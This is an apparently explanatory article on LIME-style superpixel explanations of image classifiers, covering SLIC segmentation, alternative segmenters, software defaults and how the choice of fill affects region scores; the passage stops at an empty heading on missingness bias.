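# Superpixel explanations of image classifiers: SLIC segmentation and LIME-style perturbation

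## What a superpixel explanation is and how LIME introduced it

A superpixel explanation shows which parts of an image contributed to an image classifier's answer. To make one, a program divides the image into small connected patches of similar colour, called superpixels. It hides random sets of these patches, runs the classifier on each altered image, and works out from the results how much each patch contributed. The program doesn't need access to the classifier's internals. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) made the approach widely known as LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?*

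An image classifier takes in a picture and returns a number for each class. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) studies typical examples, neural networks that take a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and return 1,000 probabilities, one for each category in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The number for a class is called its class score, or the classifier's output for that class. An output of 0.9 for "wolf" does not show whether the animal, the trees behind it or a caption in the corner produced that score. An attribution gives each pixel or patch a number that is meant to show how much it contributed to the output.

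### Why patches and not pixels

Changing one pixel at a time and watching the output is a poor way to find which parts of an image matter to a classifier. *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (2017) removes connected patches instead, because a network should be robust to the loss of a single pixel. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) reports that removing one pixel did, surprisingly, affect the prediction, and that especially sensitive pixels had the largest effects. Larger patches still gave a better picture of which parts of the image were evidence for or against a class. *RISE* (2018) warns against switching pixels on and off independently, because slight changes in pixel values can greatly change a network's confidence, and the result may then reflect the network's quirks more than the content of the picture.

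The other difficulty is the number of tests. Pixels matter in combination, so a thorough test would hide every possible set of them. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels and therefore 2^50,176 such sets, a number with about 15,000 digits. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, divided a photograph of a husky into 11 patches, which leaves 2,048 sets, few enough to try them all. With 100 patches there are about 10^30 sets, so a program has to sample them, but it still has far fewer combinations to sample from than it would with individual pixels.

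Each patch is called a superpixel, a connected group of pixels with similar colour that a program handles as one unit. A segmentation divides the whole image into regions that do not overlap. A region can be a superpixel, a grid square or the outline of an object.

### Superpixels and sliding squares before 2016

Superpixels come from work on image segmentation, rather than on explaining classifiers. Ren and Malik (2003), in *Learning a Classification Model for Segmentation*, wanted a computer to divide photographs along the lines people draw. They first grouped the pixels into superpixels, because pixels are an artefact of how a camera stores a scene and there are too many of them to optimise over. On their project page, *Superpixel*, they acknowledge that vision researchers had already been using small regions for a while to save computation. Their project added a check on how much structure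 survives the grouping. On images of 240 by 160 pixels, 200 superpixels had borders within two pixels of about 90% of the boundaries that people had marked.

Researchers later used superpixels for other tasks, including depth estimation and human body modelling, both listed in *Uniform Information Segmentation* (2016). For these tasks they wanted superpixels that were compact, similar in size and quick to compute. *SLIC Superpixels*, a technical report, presented SLIC as an algorithm that met these requirements. SLIC groups pixels by colour and position together.

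Zeiler and Fergus covered parts of images to test whether a neural network classifier was finding the object or relying on its surroundings. They slid a grey square across each image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. For a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the top answer stayed "pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but changed to "tennis ball" when the square covered the dog's face and left the ball visible. In a photograph of a car, covering the wheel affected the output most.

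A sliding square ignores what is in the picture, so it can cover half an ear and a piece of sofa. The experimenter also has to choose its size and fill. The appendix to *Grad-CAM* (2016) compares squares from 10 by 10 to 90 by 90 pixels and settles on 35 by 35 as a compromise between sharp and smooth maps. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) recounts that later researchers replaced the grey with random pixel values to lower the risk that the square itself would resemble something the network detects.

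*Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) came closest to LIME. Its method divides a photograph of a scene into segments that follow edges, then repeatedly removes the segment whose loss least reduces the classifier's output for the correct class. It stops just before the classifier would get the image wrong, leaving a simplified picture that the network still recognises. Like LIME, the method removes regions that follow the image and measures the classifier's response, but it does not give each region a number.

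### What LIME added

Ribeiro and colleagues observed that an explanation need not describe the image in the same terms as the classifier. The classifier works on three colour values for every pixel, which a person can't use as an explanation. LIME therefore describes the image again as a list of ones and zeros, with one entry per superpixel. An entry is one if the superpixel is present and zero if the program has greyed it out. Ribeiro and colleagues called this description the "interpretable representation". For a text classifier, the entries stand for words.

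Each such list is a mask, and the fill is whatever replaces the pixels of a hidden region. LIME draws many masks at random, builds the corresponding images and collects the classifier's output for each. It then fits a surrogate model, a simple formula that predicts the classifier's output from the mask alone. The surrogate is usually a weighted sum, fitted by a regression that gives more influence to images close to the original. A region's weight in that sum is its score.

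In LIME's name, "local" means that the surrogate has to match the classifier only on altered versions of the image being explained, and "model-agnostic" means that the classifier can be of any kind, since LIME uses only its outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that others had already perturbed inputs to explain predictions, but they objected that the earlier methods ignored how much a person can take in and could produce thousands of non-zero weights. LIME limits the number of regions in an explanation.

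The paper that introduced LIME also describes a case the method cannot explain. If a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no pattern of present and absent patches will reveal the reason, because the sepia covers the whole image. *LIMEcraft* (Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek, 2021) argues more broadly that methods that perturb parts of an image show where the important parts are, but not whether their colour, shape or brightness influenced the classifier.

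### The dog with the guitar

Ribeiro and colleagues first demonstrated LIME on images using Google's pretrained Inception network and a picture of a dog with a guitar. The network's three highest outputs were 0.32 for "electric guitar", 0.24 for "acoustic guitar" and 0.21 for "Labrador". LIME explains one class at a time, so they produced three explanations, each limited to ten superpixels, with the rest of the image in grey.

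The guitar in the picture is acoustic, so the network's top answer, "electric guitar", is wrong. The explanation for that answer included the fretboard, which both kinds of guitar have. Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that the mistake was reasonable and that seeing the explanation should raise a user's trust in the network. The example shows well what the output looks like, but it is weak evidence because it is a single image, judged by whether the marked patches seemed sensible to a person. Even if the network had used something else entirely, an explanation that marked the fretboard would have looked just as convincing.

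### Huskies, wolves and snow

The second demonstration deals with that problem by using a classifier that the experimenters already knew relied on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in a data set but is not what the task is about.

Shortcuts are hard to catch because the usual test data contain them too. A text classifier in the same paper sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It correctly classified 94.0% of the held-out posts, but only 57.3% of a new set of web pages about the two subjects. It had learned to rely partly on the word "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism group.

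To get the same effect with images, Ribeiro and colleagues picked 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They trained a logistic regression classifier on features from an early layer of Inception and tested it on 60 more photographs. It predicted "wolf" when there was snow, or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal's colour, position or pose. They built in this fault on purpose to find out whether people would notice it, though retellings sometimes make it sound like an accident that LIME uncovered.

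The 27 participants were graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Each first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions and no explanations. Eight predictions were correct. The two errors were a wolf without snow, labelled "husky", and a husky in snow, labelled "wolf". The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same ten images with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions. Three independent evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow, the background or something equivalent.

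| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, and Ribeiro and colleagues add that students were much more certain about snow the second time, whereas before they had all speculated about other patterns as well. They also acknowledge that the sample is small. Everyone looked at the same ten pictures twice, and no comparison group took a second look without explanations, so some of the improvement may come from looking again. Twelve students had spotted the snow before seeing any explanations. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a later husky-and-wolf experiment that put each of its 84 participants in a single condition and asked them to predict the classifier's answers on new images without seeing explanations, which is harder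 to do by guessing.

The classifier reacted to snow "or light background at the bottom". LIME marked patches of the image, which the students described as snow. These patches cannot show whether the classifier used the texture of snow or merely a pale strip along the lower edge.

### In what sense a score is causal

A high score for a patch of snow is a narrow causal claim. It is based on removing the snow from the input and seeing the output change, not on finding that snow and the answer "wolf" tend to occur together.

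*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) treats an algorithm's inputs as causes of its output and distinguishes them from the true features of the object. The two normally agree, but they differ in a masked image. The husky really did stand in snow, but the classifier received a grey patch. Because the experimenter changes only the classifier's input, the masking test requires no assumptions about how things in the world influence one another. It also can't show how they do, so the score doesn't explain why wolves and snow appear together in photographs.

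The claim is also relative to the fill. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an image has two regions, snow and animal, and that a classifier gives these outputs for "wolf":

| Snow | Animal | Output with grey fill | Output with white fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| shown | shown | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| shown | hidden | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| hidden | shown | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| hidden | hidden | 0.20 | 0.75 |

With grey fill, the average output is 0.85 when the snow is visible and 0.25 when it is hidden, a difference of 0.60. The difference for the animal is 0.10. With white fill, the animal's difference is still 0.10, but the snow's drops to 0.05 because this classifier responds to a white patch much as it does to snow. In *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) proved that LIME's score for a region approaches this kind of difference when there are many test images and all are weighted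 almost equally. Based on this result, they warned that a region can matter a great deal and still score near zero if the fill resembles it, as happens with the snow here.

Sokol and Flach showed how much the fill can affect a network's output, using Inception v3 and a photograph of a husky. The network gave the whole image 83% for "Eskimo dog". They then hid everything except the region that LIME had ranked highest. When they filled each hidden region with its own average colour, the output was still 77%. When they filled the hidden regions with black, it fell to 9%, and "Siberian husky" came first with 59%. They therefore questioned the famous snow result, because snow replaced by its average colour is an off-white mosaic that still looks like snow. Their finding doesn't quite undermine that result, because they tested a different classifier from the deliberately bad one, and the 60 extra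 photographs had already shown that the bad one depended on snow. A fill that resembles snow would also make snow seem less important, not more. Their finding does show that a score should be reported with the fill that produced it.

*Null importance* (2026) calls a feature causally irrelevant only if no change from one possible value to another affects the outcome. A superpixel test compares only two values, the original patch and the fill. Given enough test images, a clearly non-zero score proves that the region affects the output, but a score of zero shows only that this fill made no difference on average, and another fill might.

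### The procedure in five steps

The algorithm of Ribeiro and colleagues ends with step 3. Steps 4 and 5 check its result.

1. Divide the image into superpixels.
2. Draw random masks, put the fill in place of the hidden regions, and record the classifier's output for each altered image.
3. Fit the surrogate to the masks and outputs, read off one score per region, and mark the regions with the highest scores.
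4. Repeat with new random masks and see whether the same regions come out on top.
5. Hide the marked regions in the original image and see whether the classifier's output falls.

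## Dividing the image into superpixels with SLIC

LIME gives each superpixel a single score, so the segmentation determines which parts of the image can be scored separately. If one superpixel contains both the husky's ear and the snow behind it, its score covers both, however many masks the program tries. The number of superpixels also matters because each one adds a coefficient to the surrogate model.

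LIME's Python package divides images into superpixels with the quickshift algorithm by default. SLIC (simple linear iterative clustering) is a common alternative. Unlike quickshift, it lets the user choose the approximate number of superpixels.

### How SLIC groups the pixels

SLIC is a version of k-means, a method for sorting points into k groups. K-means starts with k provisional centres. It assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats these two steps until little changes. In SLIC the points are pixels, and each pixel has five coordinates, three for colour and two for position. The colour coordinates come from CIELAB, which has one for lightness (l) and two for hue (a and b). Small distances in CIELAB roughly match how different two colours look to a person.

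*SLIC Superpixels Compared to State-of-the-art Superpixel Methods* (Achanta, Shaji and colleagues, 2011) describes the procedure. The user chooses k, the number of superpixels. In an image of N pixels, each superpixel should then cover about N/k pixels, so a square superpixel would have sides of length S = √(N/k). SLIC places the initial superpixel centres on a regular grid, S pixels apart. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels with k = 49, each superpixel covers about 1,024 pixels, S is 32, and the initial centres form seven rows of seven.

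A centre may happen to land on the edge of an object, where its colour represents neither side well. SLIC therefore moves each centre to the pixel with the lowest gradient in the 3 by 3 window around it. The gradient measures how fast the colour changes at a point, and *SLIC Superpixels* gives it as

G(x, y) = ‖I(x+1, y) − I(x−1, y)‖² + ‖I(x, y+1) − I(x, y−1)‖²

where I(x, y) is the CIELAB colour at that position and ‖ ‖ is the length of the difference between two colours. The value is low when the pixels to the left and right have nearly the same colour, and those above and below do too. A centre moves by no more than one pixel in each direction, but that is often enough to take it off a thin edge or a noisy pixel.

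SLIC then assigns each pixel to a centre. For each centre, it searches only the surrounding square of 2S by 2S pixels, which is 64 by 64 in the example. It computes a distance D, which combines colour and position, from the centre to every pixel in that square. For each pixel, it keeps the smallest D found so far and the centre that produced it. After SLIC has gone through all the centres, each pixel has the label of the nearest centre whose square reaches it.

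SLIC then moves each centre to the average of its pixels' five coordinates, so a centre can change colour as well as position. It repeats the assignment and update steps until the centres settle. Achanta and colleagues found ten rounds enough for most images and used ten in all their experiments.

These rounds can leave a superpixel in separate pieces. For example, SLIC can assign a brown pixel on a tree trunk to a centre on a nearby brown dog, even if there is a strip of grass between them. SLIC therefore finishes by finding pieces cut off from the rest of their superpixel and merging them into a neighbouring one. In *SLIC Superpixels*, each piece joins the largest neighbouring superpixel, and this step takes less than 10% of the running time.

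### Weighing colour against position

Colour differences and distances in pixels have different units, and simply combining them would make the result depend on the size of the superpixels. With large superpixels, the pixel distances would run into the dozens and swamp the colour differences. With small ones, colour would dominate. SLIC therefore divides each distance by the largest value it expects inside a superpixel. For position that value is S. For colour there is no such natural maximum, because it varies from image to image, so Achanta and colleagues replaced it with a constant, m:

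D′ = √((d_c/m)² + (d_s/S)²)

Here d_c is the colour distance between a pixel and a centre, and d_s is their distance in the image. Multiplying everything by m does not change which centre is nearest, and it gives the form that SLIC uses:

D = √(d_c² + (d_s/S)² m²)

The constant m, called the compactness, is the colour difference that counts as much as a spatial distance of one full grid interval. Achanta and colleagues give a range of 1 to 40 and use 10 by default. The earlier technical report justified 10 as roughly the largest CIELAB distance that still corresponds to what people perceive.

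Suppose a pixel in the 224 by 224 image lies on the line between two centres, A and B. It is 8 pixels from A and 24 from B, but its colour differs from A's by 25 and from B's by only 5.

| Compactness | Distance D to A | Distance D to B | The pixel joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 10 | √(25² + (8/32)² × 10²) = 25.1 | √(5² + (24/32)² × 10²) = 9.0 | B |
| m = 40 | √(25² + (8/32)² × 40²) = 26.9 | √(5² + (24/32)² × 40²) = 30.4 | A |

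At m = 10 the pixel joins the centre with the similar colour, although that centre is three times as far away. At m = 40 it joins the closer one. The assignment switches at m = 34.6, where the SLIC distances to the two centres are equal. Low values of m therefore produce superpixels that follow edges closely but have irregular shapes and sizes. As m increases, superpixels become more compact and closer to square, and are more likely to cut across an edge.

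The effect of a given value of m depends on the software. *SLIC Superpixels* added the two distances, as d_c + (m/S) d_s, instead of taking the square root of the sum of their squares. With that formula and m = 40, the pixel in the example is exactly 35 from both centres. In the mailing-list thread *slic segmentation*, Nunez-Iglesias (2013) explained that the Python library scikit-image had handled compactness differently from the original SLIC code, and that its developers had corrected this between versions 0.8 and 0.9. The library's current reference page, *skimage.segmentation*, notes that the right value depends strongly on the image's contrast and the shapes in it, and recommends trying 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 before refining.

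### Why the cost is linear in the number of pixels

Ordinary k-means compares every pixel with every centre in each round. In the example, that takes 49 × 50,176 comparisons, or about 2.5 million. SLIC compares each centre only with the 4S² pixels in a square around it. Since S² = N/k, the k centres together need k × 4N/k = 4N comparisons, regardless of k. That is about 200,000 per round in the example, or slightly fewer because some squares extend past the image border. With 500 superpixels, ordinary k-means would need about 25 million comparisons per round, while SLIC would still need about 200,000.

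Each pixel therefore lies in about four search squares on average. This number varies as the centres move, but Achanta and colleagues report that it stays below eight in practice. The number of rounds is fixed and the final repair also takes linear time, so the running time grows in proportion to N, regardless of k.

SLIC's speed matters less for explanations than for the uses its designers had in mind. LIME segments an image once and then, by default, runs the classifier on 1,000 altered copies of it, as Garreau and Mardaoui describe. Control over the number of superpixels is a better reason to choose SLIC here.

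### Measuring how well superpixels follow edges

Achanta and colleagues compared SLIC with earlier algorithms on the Berkeley data set, 300 photographs of 321 by 481 pixels. People had divided each photograph into segments by hand about ten times. Two measures show how well a set of superpixels agrees with these human divisions.

Boundary recall is the fraction of the human-drawn boundary that lies within two pixels of a superpixel boundary. A recall of 0.8 means that a fifth of the human-drawn boundary has no superpixel boundary that close. The result depends on the tolerance, which was only one pixel in the earlier technical report.

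An algorithm can raise its boundary recall by drawing more boundaries. A grid of squares 4 pixels wide would score a perfect 1, because no pixel is more than two pixels from a line, even though the grid doesn't depend on the image. Comparisons of recall therefore make sense only between segmentations with similar numbers of superpixels, and even then a ragged outline has an advantage over a smooth one. Achanta and Süsstrunk, in *Superpixels and Polygons using Simple Non-Iterative Clustering*, also report precision, the share of superpixel boundaries that have a human-drawn line nearby.

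Under-segmentation error measures how far superpixels leak across the human-drawn boundaries. For each human-drawn segment, one adds up the full sizes of all the superpixels needed to cover it. Summing these totals over all the segments, subtracting the number of pixels in the image and dividing by that number gives the error:

U = (1/N) × (Σᵢ Σⱼ |sⱼ| − N)

Here |sⱼ| is the size of superpixel j, and the inner sum includes only superpixels that have more than 5% of their pixels inside segment i. The 5% threshold allows for small inaccuracies in the human drawing. If no superpixel crosses a boundary, each one is counted once, so the sum equals N and the error is zero.

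Suppose an image of 1,000 pixels has two human-drawn segments, of 460 and 540 pixels, and is divided into ten superpixels of 100 pixels each. Four superpixels lie entirely in the smaller segment and five in the larger. The tenth has 60 pixels in the smaller segment and 40 in the larger. Covering the smaller segment takes five superpixels, or 500 pixels, and covering the larger takes six, or 600. The undersegmentation error is (1,100 − 1,000)/1,000 = 0.10.

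However, only 40 pixels are on the wrong side of the boundary. The measure penalises the tenth superpixel on both sides, which Achanta and Süsstrunk, following Neubert and Protzel, treat as a flaw. Their corrected version assigns each superpixel to the segment it overlaps most and counts only the pixels outside that segment. The corrected error in the example is 40/1,000, or 0.04. Values from the two versions are not comparable.

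### SLIC against quickshift and Felzenszwalb–Huttenlocher

Of the algorithms that Achanta and colleagues tested, LIME users most often encounter SLIC, quickshift and the Felzenszwalb–Huttenlocher method. The boundary figures are for about 500 superpixels per image and use the original, uncorrected under-segmentation error.

| | SLIC | Quickshift | Felzenszwalb–Huttenlocher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary recall (higher is better) | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
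| Under-segmentation error (lower is better) | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Time, 320 × 240 image | 0.36 s | 4.66 s | 1.08 s* |
| Time, 2048 × 1536 image | 14.94 s | 181 s | 90.95 s* |
| Accuracy of an object-labelling system using the superpixels | 76.9% | 75.1% | 74.6% |
| User sets the number of superpixels | yes | no | no |

*Includes a search for settings that give the wanted number of superpixels. A single run on the larger image takes 18.19 seconds.

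These results come from SLIC's own designers, and they show only small differences in boundary quality. Felzenszwalb–Huttenlocher has the highest recall, which *SLIC Superpixels* attributes partly to its placing many segments close to the edges of objects, but it also leaks the most. Achanta and colleagues report that SLIC has higher recall than Felzenszwalb–Huttenlocher when m is below 10. SLIC was about twelve times as fast as quickshift at both sizes. The times were measured on a 2.26 GHz dual-core computer, so the ratios are more informative than the seconds.

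For explanations, the number of superpixels is a larger problem. At 500 per Berkeley photograph, each superpixel covers about 310 pixels, or roughly 18 by 18. Explanations commonly use about 50 to 100. Garreau and Mardaoui, for instance, show an image divided into 72 superpixels and use about 100 in their experiments. If a Berkeley photograph were divided into 50 to 100 superpixels, each would be about 39 to 56 pixels across. An image divided into regions that large has far less boundary to match the lines people drew, so an algorithm that does well at 500 superpixels may not do well at 50.

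Achanta and Süsstrunk later compared algorithms on the same photographs, using 50 to 2,000 superpixels, and found that SLIC remained competitive with newer ones. They included Felzenszwalb–Huttenlocher but not quickshift. Both comparisons measure how closely segment boundaries match lines that people drew. They don't test whether a segmentation gives better explanations of a classifier.

### Other ways to form the regions

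Like SLIC, quickshift treats pixels as points with colour and position, but it doesn't start from a set of centres. Garreau (2022), in *How to scale hyperparameters for quickshift image segmentation*, describes the scikit-image implementation. The program first computes a density for each pixel, which is high when many nearby pixels have a similar colour. Each neighbour within a square window adds exp(−(d_s² + d_c²)/(2h²)) to the density, where d_s and d_c are its distances from the pixel in position and colour, h is the kernel size, and the window extends 3h pixels in each direction. The program then links every pixel to the nearest pixel with a higher density, measuring distance in colour and position together. It drops links longer than a set maximum, and the pixels that remain linked form a superpixel around one density peak. A third setting, the ratio, sets the weight given to colour.

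Quickshift's kernel size h and maximum distance d control the number of superpixels, but nobody can tell in advance what that number will be. Garreau calculated the average for a flat area, meaning a single colour with a little noise, using a slightly simplified quickshift. There is about one superpixel per πd² pixels if d is at most 3h, and one per 36h² pixels if d is much larger than the window. With scikit-image's default settings, h = 5 and d = 10, a flat image of 224 by 224 pixels would have about 160 superpixels, ignoring border effects. Doubling both settings would reduce that to about 40.

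Quickshift therefore also splits a plain sky or wall into many pieces, although there is nothing in it to separate. In one of Garreau's examples, a fairly uniform part of a photograph breaks into 56 superpixels. Quickshift does seem to follow the boundaries between areas of different colour well. Achanta and colleagues found that the quickshift code they tested did not guarantee that each superpixel was in one piece.

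The Felzenszwalb–Huttenlocher method starts with each pixel as its own group. It goes through the links between neighbouring pixels from the smallest colour difference to the largest, and merges the two groups on either side of a link if the difference is small compared with the variation inside each group. The scale setting adds an allowance to that comparison, equal to the scale divided by the group's size, so small groups merge more easily than large ones. A higher scale gives fewer and larger segments. Two other settings control the initial blur and the minimum segment size. The user controls the number of segments only indirectly, and segment sizes vary greatly with local contrast.

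One segment can cover a whole sky while another covers a shirt button. *Image Segmentation*, in the documentation for visualime, another Python implementation of LIME, warns that such differences in size distort LIME's usual measure of how far an altered image is from the original. That measure counts hidden segments, so hiding the sky counts the same as hiding the button. The documentation recommends comparing the images themselves instead.

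Watershed algorithms treat the image's gradient as a landscape in which edges are ridges and smooth areas are valleys. Water rises from a set of starting points, called markers, and boundaries form where the water from two markers meets. The resulting regions are often very irregular. Compact watershed, which Neubert and Protzel introduced, makes them more regular by also considering each pixel's distance from the marker. The number of markers sets the number of regions, and a compactness setting works much like m in SLIC. scikit-image uses the plain watershed unless the user sets compactness above zero.

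A plain grid divides the image into equal squares, regardless of its content. Squares 32 pixels wide divide a 224 by 224 image into 49 regions. SLIC places its first centres on the same kind of grid, and with a very high m its superpixels stay close to squares. Achanta and colleagues used uniform squares as the baseline in their comparison. A grid always produces connected regions in the expected number, and the regions are the same for every image of the same size, but its lines cut across objects. None of the methods here, including the grid, recognises objects, unlike learned segmenters, which are neural networks trained to outline them.

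### SLICO and SNIC

Using one value of m for a whole image is a compromise. A low m makes superpixels ragged in grass, where colours differ strongly throughout, but a high m may make SLIC miss a faint edge in the sky. SLICO sets the compactness separately for each superpixel, using the largest colour distance within it. If colours vary by up to 40 in a grass superpixel and by up to 4 in a sky superpixel, a given colour difference counts ten times as much in the sky. scikit-image offers SLICO as "SLIC-zero" and uses the user's compactness only as a starting value.

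Achanta and colleagues tested adaptive SLIC, a closely related method that adjusts the scales for both position and colour. Its superpixels were more consistently compact, and the user never had to set m, but its boundary recall was lower than ordinary SLIC's.

SNIC (simple non-iterative clustering), by Achanta and Süsstrunk, keeps SLIC's grid of starting points and its combination of colour and position, but grows the superpixels outwards in a single pass. It keeps a queue of candidate pixels, ordered by their distance from the centre of the superpixel they might join. It takes the closest candidate, gives it that superpixel's label, updates the superpixel's average colour and position, and adds the pixel's unlabelled neighbours to the queue. When the queue is empty, every pixel has a label.

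A pixel can join only a superpixel that it touches, so SNIC's superpixels are connected from the start and need no repair. A centre settles within about the first 50 pixels, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be alike. On the Berkeley photographs, SNIC was faster than SLIC, used less memory and had the best balance of recall and precision among the algorithms tested. Achanta led the work on both SLIC and SNIC. scikit-image does not include SNIC, so LIME users need separate code for it.

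### Software defaults

Implementations of LIME differ in their default segmentation. Xplique, a toolkit with its own version of LIME, uses scikit-image's quickshift, as the original does. The R version, which RDocumentation (2025) lists at release 0.5.4, has a SLIC function instead. Its function for previewing the superpixels, described in R Documentation's *plot_superpixels*, has a default setting of 50 superpixels.

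| Software | Algorithm | Default settings |
|---|---|---|
| LIME for Python | quickshift | kernel size 4, maximum distance 200, ratio 0.2 |
| scikit-image | quickshift | kernel size 5, maximum distance 10, ratio 1 |
| scikit-image | SLIC | about 100 superpixels, compactness 10, at most 10 rounds, no blurring |
| scikit-image | Felzenszwalb–Huttenlocher | scale 1, blur 0.8, minimum size 20 pixels |
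| scikit-image | watershed | markers at local minima, compactness 0 |
| LIME for R (preview function) | SLIC | 50 superpixels, compactness 20, 10 rounds |
| visualime | SLIC | 250 superpixels, compactness 2 |

LIME's Python package runs scikit-image's quickshift with its own settings. The maximum distance of 200 is so large that it rarely cuts a link, so the kernel size mainly determines the number of superpixels. By Garreau's formula, a flat 224 by 224 image would then have about 87 superpixels instead of 160. The low ratio gives colour less weight. Users can change these settings, and the code example in Snyk's *lime.wrappers.scikit_image.SegmentationAlgorithm* passes LIME a quickshift with a kernel size of 1, which produces much smaller regions.

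Even an algorithm that accepts a target number of regions may return a different number. In scikit-image's published comparison, which uses a photograph of an astronaut reduced to 256 by 256 pixels, SLIC returned 196 superpixels for a target of 250, and watershed returned 256 regions from 250 requested markers. Felzenszwalb–Huttenlocher produced 194 segments at a scale of 100, and quickshift produced 695 superpixels with a kernel size of 3 and a maximum distance of 6. Garreau's formula gives about 580 for a flat image of that size, so most of quickshift's total probably comes from the settings rather than the content of the photograph. To get about 70 regions from quickshift or Felzenszwalb–Huttenlocher, a user has to run the algorithm, count the regions and adjust the settings.

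## Hiding superpixels and querying the classifier

Once the image is divided into superpixels, LIME hides a random selection of them in each test image. The user chooses what replaces the hidden superpixels.

### Drawing the masks

For an image with d superpixels, LIME draws a mask z with d independent entries, each equally likely to be 1 or 0. A 1 leaves the corresponding superpixel visible, and a 0 hides it.

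The program also prepares a replacement image, a copy of the original in which the fill already covers every region. Each pixel of a test image then comes from one of these two pictures:

x_u = z_j ξ_u + (1 − z_j) ξ̄_u

Here u is a pixel, j is the superpixel that contains it, ξ_u is the pixel's original value and ξ̄_u is its value in the replacement image. The pixel keeps its original value if z_j is one and takes the replacement value if z_j is zero. In a colour image, the formula applies separately to the red, green and blue channels.

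By default, LIME queries the classifier on 1,000 test images. It hides each superpixel in about half of them and shows it in the rest, so every query helps to estimate every superpixel's score.

Tossing a coin for each superpixel also hides about half the regions in nearly all test images. With 100 superpixels, the average number hidden is 50 and the standard deviation is 5, so about 96% of masks hide between 40 and 60. The fill therefore makes up about half of what the classifier receives. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024), in *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations*, point out that images with only a few hidden regions are almost absent from the sample, although LIME is meant to describe the classifier's behaviour close to the original image. They propose drawing the masks by stratified sampling instead.

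### What each fill measures

By default, LIME fills a hidden region with its mean colour, but users can choose a fixed colour such as black or grey instead. Other methods use a blurred copy of the region, random noise, or new content from a generative model. None of these fills truly removes the region, because most image classifiers need a value for every pixel.

| Fill | What survives of the region | What a fall in the output shows |
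|---|---|---|
| The region's mean colour | Its overall colour and its outline | The classifier used detail inside the region |
| One fixed colour | Its outline | The classifier responds less to a flat patch of that colour than to the region |
| Blurred copy | Its colours and coarse shapes | The classifier used fine detail |
| Generated content | Whatever the generator can infer from the surroundings | The classifier used something that the surroundings don't imply |

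If a superpixel covers several stripes on a zebra, mean fill turns them flat grey, so a fall in the output shows that the classifier used the stripes. A generator that fills the superpixel using the rest of the zebra may paint the stripes back in, and the output may then hardly change.

Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, measured how well different fills remove an object from an image. They took 1,000 photographs of birds, used a segmentation network to find each bird's outline, and filled the outline in four ways. An Inception-v3 network classified 92.3% of the original photographs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 26.4% when the bird was blurred, 13.3% when it was filled with grey, 8.9% with generated content and 4.4% with noise.

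Some of the remaining correct answers may come from the surroundings, since open water is evidence for a duck. Low accuracy doesn't prove that the bird was cleanly removed. Noise gave the lowest accuracy, but a bird-shaped patch of static may cause errors for reasons unrelated to the missing bird. The result for blur is easier to interpret, because in a separate set of 2,000 images, the average output for the correct class was still 0.32 after Agarwal and Nguyen blurred the whole picture.

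### Why mean fill can miss an important superpixel

SLIC and quickshift are designed to find regions of uniform colour, and mean fill gives every pixel in a hidden region that region's mean colour, so the better the segmentation works, the less the fill changes the image. If every pixel in a region already has the mean colour, ξ_u equals ξ̄_u, and hiding the region leaves the test image unchanged, even if the classifier depends heavily on that region.

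Garreau and Mardaoui worked out the score for a linear classifier, whose output is a sum of pixel values, each multiplied by a coefficient λ_u. With enough test images, the score of region j is

score_j = Σ λ_u (ξ_u − ξ̄_u)

where the sum runs over the pixels in the region. Under mean fill, a perfectly uniform region therefore scores exactly zero, however large its coefficients are. For other classifiers the region's effect in the test is also zero, and only chance and the way the regression weights the images can move the fitted score slightly away from it.

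Mean fill can also give a score of zero to a non-uniform region that contributes to the output. Suppose a region has four pixels with brightness 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9, and the classifier multiplies each by 0.5. The region adds 0.5 × 3.2 = 1.6 to the output. With black fill, where ξ̄_u is zero, its score is 1.6. With mean fill, where ξ̄_u is 0.8, its score is 0.5 × (−0.1 + 0 + 0 + 0.1) = 0, because this classifier responds only to the region's average brightness, which mean fill preserves.

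Fixed colours have the same weakness wherever the image happens to match them, as white fill does with snow.

The effect also appears in real networks. Rashid and colleagues divided a photograph of an indigo bunting, a blue bird, into 84 superpixels to explain the answer of a ResNet-50 network, which had identified the bird with an output of 99.49%. With mean fill, most of the masked images still gave outputs close to the original, perhaps because the patches of bird stayed blue. With black fill, the outputs covered the whole range. A surrogate can only distinguish between regions if the outputs vary, so mean fill gave it much less information here.

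Changing the fill colour does not always help. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) tested eight simple fills on a photograph of a sticking plaster for which ordinary LIME had failed to rank the plaster first. The fills included black, the mean colour of the whole image, the mean colour of the neighbouring superpixels and the median colour along the image's border. None put the plaster first. Lindl and colleagues attribute this to fills that resemble the hidden region and outlines that reveal its contents. They chose the image because LIME had failed on it, so it doesn't show how common such failures are.

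### Missingness bias

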